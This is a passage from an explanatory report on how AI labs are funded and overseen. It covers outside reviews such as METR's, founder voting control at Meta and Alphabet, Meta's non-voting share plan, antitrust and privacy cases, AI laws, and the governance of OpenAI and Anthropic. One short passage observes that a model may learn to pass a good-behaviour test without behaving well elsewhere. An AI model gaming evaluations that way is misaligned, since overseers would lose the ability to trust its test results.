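| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and private information about use and monitoring | Redact its own private information or withdraw without anyone being told, but not veto the public report |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact it; it did neither |
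| Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had |

The joint exercise gave METR the same kinds of access at two platform-funded labs as at two independent ones. Its results don't help compare the labs, because METR tried not to invite comparisons. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with the labs. METR could test models at Google and Meta, but there seems to be no public review of either company's risk reports as detailed as the reviews of Anthropic's.

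Anthropic looks both better and worse than its rivals because it has exposed more of its reasoning to criticism, and so has received more criticism. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an independent audit. They also worried that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some of their outside testers.

Better access wouldn't solve everything. Cotra argues that it's too early to talk about auditing these risks, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. A lab may report that its model did well on a test of good behaviour, but training may have taught the model to pass that test without making it behave well elsewhere. More money from a parent company or investors can pay for more tests, but researchers still have to work out what to measure.

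### Whether a rich parent protects safety work

Safety research seldom earns money directly, and a lab that publishes it also gives the results to its competitors. A parent company with large profits should find such research easier to afford than a lab that has to justify each expense to investors. At an assumed $2 million per researcher, including computing, a team of 200 safety researchers would cost $400 million a year, which is less than one day of Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

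Google DeepMind's record partly supports the argument. Alphabet has paid for the lab's safety research for years, even when the lab had almost no outside customers. But Anthropic could also pay for a safety team that size from its reserves, while Mistral or Z.ai would find $400 million a year much harder to afford. A lab's ability to pay for safety research seems to depend more on its size than on whether it has a parent company.

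The usual reply is that work that earns nothing is also the easiest to cut, because a safety team has no sales figures to show when head office decides which projects deserve more money. The cuts at the oil companies Lamont studied fit this pattern, and so do Meta's limits on its safety staff's computing. But OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team shows that independent labs can neglect safety work too.

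Research published up to May 2026 showed no sign of such cuts. Google DeepMind and Meta were both publishing safety papers faster than in 2025. But much of the work behind those papers must have been done before data centre spending had used up either company's free cash flow. If parent companies cut safety work first, the effect should appear in papers from 2027.

Independent labs may have an advantage because safety can help them sell their models. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on being careful, and a bank or hospital may choose its models for that reason, so it could lose customers if it neglected safety. Google and Alibaba also sell models to businesses and face some of the same pressure, while people who use Meta's free apps have less reason to ask how it tests its models. But customers mostly reward safety they can notice, such as reliable answers and data protection. They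 give a lab much less reason to pay for research on controlling models it hasn't built yet.

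## Who can hold each kind of lab to account

Outsiders can restrain a lab only if they know what it is doing and have some way to stop it, and few have both. METR has examined unreleased models at four companies but can't block a release, while Meta's shareholders own the company but know less about its models than METR does. Most people with real power over a platform company have it for reasons unrelated to AI, such as protecting investors, competition or children.

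### Founders with most of the votes

Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares, with ten votes for each founder's share and one for each ordinary share. Mark Zuckerberg owns only about 13.4% of Meta but has 60.6% of the votes, according to Gerut's *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026). He can therefore elect every director by himself. At Alphabet, Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes in April 2026 and Sergey Brin had 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). They have a majority only if they vote together.

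Other shareholders can put proposals to the annual meeting, but these usually ask the board for a report, and the board doesn't have to comply even if a proposal passes. The table gives the votes on AI proposals. The Meta results come from PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* for 2025 and Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The Alphabet results for 2025 come from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025).

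| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour | Estimate for outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Report on the data used in AI | 9.9% | about 32% |
| Meta, 2026 | The same report | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta, 2026 | Privacy assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on the data used in AI | 12.3% | about 37% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Human rights assessment of AI-targeted advertising | 14.3% | about 43% |
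| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on discrimination by generative AI | 0.5% | about 1% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the data used in AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight as a formal duty of the audit committee | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 5% |

Neither company publishes how outside shareholders voted. To estimate this for Meta's 2026 meeting, corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against each proposal and excludes those votes. On the data proposal, Meta counted 504 million votes for and 4,447 million against. Subtracting Zuckerberg's 3,419 million leaves 1,028 million against, so about 33% of the other votes were in favour. The Alphabet estimates exclude all the ten-vote shares, including those of other insiders. The 2025 estimates are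 rougher because they assume that insiders had as many votes as in 2026 and, for Meta, that turnout was similar.

On these estimates, all ten proposals would have failed even if the founders hadn't voted. But the founders' votes did defeat proposals in 2026 to give every share one vote, which won the support of about 85% of outside votes at Meta and 96% at Alphabet.

The AI proposals were also fairly modest. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, filed the 2026 data proposals at both companies. In the one on chatbots, it asked how Meta uses people's conversations to choose advertisements, and the board answered that its existing privacy reviews were enough, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc*. None of the ten included a request for the lab's budget or for a say in whether to release a model. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in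 October 2025, which met once that year, and later cited it as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal.

Control varies more among the Chinese companies. A partnership of senior managers nominates most of Alibaba's directors. Tencent has no such arrangement, and its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company. In 2021, a Chinese state fund took a 1% stake in a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and a seat on the subsidiary's board.

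### Meta's plan for shares without votes

Selling new shares normally weakens a founder's control. Zuckerberg has about 3.42 billion of Meta's 5.64 billion votes, so Meta could issue about 1.2 billion ordinary shares before he fell to half:

3.42 ÷ (5.64 + 1.20) = 50%

Issuing 1.2 billion shares at an assumed $600 each would raise $720 billion, close to the $700 billion figure that Gerut takes from a Meta filing. Meta could therefore sell shares to pay for a lot of data centres without ending Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority.

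In May 2026, managers gave Meta's board forecasts showing that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Zuckerberg told a committee of directors that he wouldn't support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. After eight months and 33 meetings, the committee agreed to a new class of non-voting shares, Class C.

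Under the plan, every shareholder would receive one Class C share for each share they own. Meta could then sell more Class C shares to raise cash. It could also use them to buy companies and recruit AI researchers, as Hoffman (2026) notes in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*. Zuckerberg could sell a fifth of his own Class C shares immediately, for example to pay a wealth tax proposed in California. He could sell the rest only by giving up an equal number of voting shares.

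The committee did get Zuckerberg to accept less than he wanted. He first asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, which the committee called "excessive" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). If he had received those shares and been free to sell them all, he could have kept 60.6% of the votes while owning about 0.6% of the company. Under the final terms, selling the unrestricted fifth of his Class C shares would reduce his stake from 13.4% to about 12.1%. If Meta later sold more Class C shares, his stake would fall further, but his share of the votes would not change.

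Two pension and benefit funds and two individual investors sued in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, on 27 October. They said that Zuckerberg had "bullied" the committee and that its members weren't independent of him. Meta replied that every committee member was an independent director and that the full board had approved the plan unanimously.

Meta had planned to create its Class C shares on 19 January 2027. It asked for a full trial before then, but the court instead set a hearing in early January on whether to block the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Meta then agreed not to issue any of the shares while the case continues, though its new charter still takes effect in January (Dobler, 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*). *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's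 Voting Power* (Scott, 2026) reports that the court has combined ten lawsuits and will hear them in April.

The plaintiffs have a real chance. The same court recently blocked a plan to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet company. Cloudflare is seeking a quick appeal. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports both cases. Meta, then called Facebook, also proposed non-voting shares in 2016 but dropped the idea in 2017, just before a trial.

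A few shareholders have therefore achieved more in court than outside investors have by voting. But the case is about whether the directors treated shareholders fairly, so the judge won't examine how Meta trains or tests its models. If Meta loses, it can still borrow or sell ordinary shares.

Lawsuits over past failures have had even less effect on the money. In 2025, a shareholder case about Meta directors' oversight of user privacy was settled for $190 million, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's operations bring in that much cash in about half a day.

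### What a fall in the share price can change

Investors without votes can still sell their shares. Alphabet's stock fell by more than 11% after its October 2026 results, and The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) linked the drop to both disappointing search revenue and the cash spent on AI. Alphabet doesn't appear to have cut any AI plans in response.

A falling share price seems to have influenced Meta's spending in 2022, when the shares lost almost two thirds of their value. The investor Altimeter Capital published a letter urging Zuckerberg to cut jobs and capital expenditure. Within weeks Meta announced 11,000 job cuts, and by February 2023 it had reduced its planned capital expenditure for that year from $34–39 billion to $30–33 billion. Zuckerberg could have ignored the letter, but a collapse in the share price makes staff harder to keep because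 they receive much of their pay in shares. Meta's revenue was also falling, so it might have cut spending anyway.

Investors objected to Meta's spending again in October 2025, and the company lost $214 billion of market value, according to PRI. This time its revenue was growing by 26%. Its capital expenditure then roughly doubled, from $72 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026.

Investors who want lower costs don't necessarily make a company safer. Meta's cuts of 2022 and early 2023 also fell on its safety staff.

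Lenders have even less reason to ask about a lab's models, as long as the parent company can repay its loans. Share buyers were also willing to fund Alphabet, which in June 2026 increased one part of its share sale from $30 billion to about $35 billion after investors ordered more than it had offered (Alphabet, 2026). OpenAI's backers have to judge the lab itself, but they also mostly want to know whether they will get their money back.

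### Why a lab can stay inside a larger segment

American accounting rules don't require a company to report a business separately just because it is large or controversial. A part of the company counts as an operating segment only if it meets three conditions:

1. It carries out business activities that can earn revenue and incur expenses, including sales to other parts of the company.
2. It has its own financial results.
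3. The "chief operating decision maker", usually the chief executive, regularly reviews those results to judge its performance and decide how much money it gets.

Once a company has identified its operating segments, it generally has to report separately any segment that makes up at least 10% of the total for all segments in revenue, assets, or profit or loss. For the profit-or-loss test, the company compares a loss-making segment's loss with the combined profit of its profitable segments or the combined losses of its loss-making ones, whichever is larger.

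Meta's lab would probably pass the size test. A $5 billion loss in the September quarter, for example, would have been about 16% of what the rest of Family of Apps earned before the legal charge. Meta can leave the lab inside Family of Apps because its managers treat the apps and the lab as one business. A research department that mainly serves other parts of a company often doesn't count as a segment. Alphabet can report model development among its central costs for the same reason.

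The rule is meant to let investors see a company as its managers do, but it also gives those managers a good deal of control over what investors see. In 2017 and 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rule, asked Alphabet why it didn't report YouTube separately. Alphabet answered that Larry Page, then its chief executive, didn't review YouTube's results separately. Alphabet began to publish YouTube's advertising revenue in 2020, but it still doesn't publish YouTube's profit.

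Since 2024, companies have also had to publish each segment's main expenses, if the chief decision maker regularly sees them. This gives investors more detail about Family of Apps but doesn't separate the lab from Instagram. Alibaba, which also follows American accounting rules, now reports its lab as a segment, so the rules allow a platform company to do this. The SEC could press Meta to do the same if it found that Zuckerberg reviewed the lab's results separately. Investors would then learn what the lab costs, but the SEC couldn't tell Meta to spend less.

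Independent labs don't have this problem once they list their shares, because the lab is the whole company. Until then, they can disclose even less to the public than Meta does, as OpenAI still can.

### Competition cases and the teen settlement

A regulator could weaken a platform-funded lab by reducing its parent company's income. The US antitrust case over Google's search engine looked like the best opportunity. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine.

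The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped that request in March 2025 after Anthropic objected. In September 2025 Mehta let Google keep Chrome and go on paying for default placement. His main orders, which last six years, were:

- Google can't sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app.
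- It has to give qualified competitors some of its search data, and let them buy search results from it.
- Its default contracts can last only one year, a limit Mehta added in December 2025.

These orders affect how Google distributes its lab's chatbot, and they may help rivals such as OpenAI. They have had little visible effect on the money that pays for the lab, since Google's search revenue is still growing. Even a complete ban on default payments might have left Google with more cash at first, since it spent $26.3 billion on them in 2021. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

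The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta threatened the lab's income much more directly. The FTC wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and the research firm eMarketer had forecast that Instagram would bring in about half of Meta's American advertising revenue in 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025. He found that Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that the FTC hadn't proved that Meta still had a monopoly. The FTC has appealed.

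The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which covers Alphabet, Meta and ByteDance, forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making people choose between letting it combine their data for advertising and paying for a version without advertisements. Meta's operations bring in that much cash in less than a day. Since January 2026 Meta has also had to offer Europeans a free option with less personalised advertisements, which may cost it more than the fine.

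The same law could have limited the data available to the lab. When Meta began training AI on Europeans' public posts in 2025, a German consumer group argued that this illegally combined data from Facebook and Instagram. A court in Cologne refused to stop the training. Its preliminary view was that the law didn't forbid putting posts from both services into one training set without linking the data to individual people.

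American states have made Meta pay much larger sums. Its August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health will cost an average of about $1.8 billion a year for ten years. That yearly average is about 1.3% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026. The amount depends partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate, according to Gerut. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta raised the lower end of its capital expenditure forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion in the same results that included the charge for the settlement.

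The New Mexico privacy case came closer to threatening the funding of Meta's AI lab. The judge ordered a $25 billion penalty, about 18% of Meta's capital expenditure for a year. The jury had found so many violations that he could have ordered nearly $220 billion, and Meta had only $82.4 billion in cash and securities. A court ruling on privacy could therefore have forced Meta to stop building data centres, though a higher court might well have reduced such a penalty.

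Chinese regulators have cut a platform's income without a long court case. They approved no new video games between July 2021 and April 2022, and Tencent did not get another major commercial game approved until late 2022. They also fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market power. Tencent's lab now depends partly on income from games, so another freeze could reduce its funding even if the government wanted the company to spend more on AI.

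### Laws and promises about AI

Rules written for AI pay little attention to where a lab's money comes from.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | What they have to provide | Main power over a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models, with more duties for those in companies with revenue above $500 million a year | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents to the state | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
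| The EU's AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for the most capable models | Documents about training, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China | A security assessment and details of the algorithm, mostly for regulators | Refusal or suspension of a service |
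| The White House accord of September 2026 | Companies that chose to sign | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | None in law, because the promises are voluntary |

SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own. Meta's lab therefore has the stricter duties even though Muse earns very little, because Facebook's advertising revenue counts too. An independent lab with a similar model and little revenue would have fewer duties. But the $1 million fine is small for a large lab of either kind, and Alphabet makes that much operating profit in about three minutes.

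A European fine could be much larger for a platform company than for an independent lab, because it can be based on revenue from advertising as well as AI. Meta could be fined around $6 billion for a violation by its lab, which is 3% of its 2025 revenue. The maximum for Anthropic, based on its 2025 revenue, would be about $135 million. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

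The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the act. Google, which pays for AI with advertising, signed it in 2025, as did the independent labs OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which also pays for AI with advertising, refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies.

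China's rules cover services for the public but generally not research or models that a company uses only internally. Regulators can therefore keep a lab's chatbot off the market without learning much about the lab's most capable unreleased models.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline puts the White House accord into practice, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether an auditor will test models or only check that a company has followed its own procedures. The accord doesn't give anyone the power to fine a company for hiring a friendly auditor.

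### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

The American government can force a company to take a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that companies can provide to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

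Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration is in effect licensing AI models. An executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and specifically said that companies wouldn't need a licence. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether officials stop models because of danger, foreign policy or something else.

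An order like this should hurt an independent lab more than a platform-funded one. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from its models, so a long ban on the best ones could quickly leave it short of money for computing. Google could lose its newest Gemini model for three weeks and still sell search advertisements, perhaps with an older model writing the answers. But a platform company needs the government's goodwill in more areas, including competition cases and privacy law, so officials may be able to persuade it without a formal order.

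### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies that are supposed to put the public interest ahead of investors' profits. Their records are very different.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board controlled the company that raised money from investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the lab without its staff, many of whom hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

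In 2025 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities, and OpenAI changed the plan after talks with them. Under the structure that began in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company but could appoint and remove all the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release but hasn't publicly done so. When the structure began, almost the same people sat on both boards, so directors who judge a model's danger also have to think about the company's need for money.

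The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose some of the directors, and Anthropic designed it to gain the right to choose a majority over time. The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. By April 2026, directors it had chosen made up most of the board.

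The Trust has appointed directors without a public fight, whereas OpenAI's old board set one off when it dismissed the chief executive. But there is no public case of the Trust or its directors overruling Anthropic's managers on safety. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Its policy had required the board to consult the Trust about changes, but neither Anthropic nor the Trust has said whether the trustees objected. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

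None of the platform companies has given an outside body similar power over its lab. DeepMind's founders tried to get a more independent structure from Google and failed. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 but never publicly named its members. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts, and in April 2025 it criticised Meta for changing its moderation rules "hastily". However, the board has no authority over when Meta releases a new Muse model.
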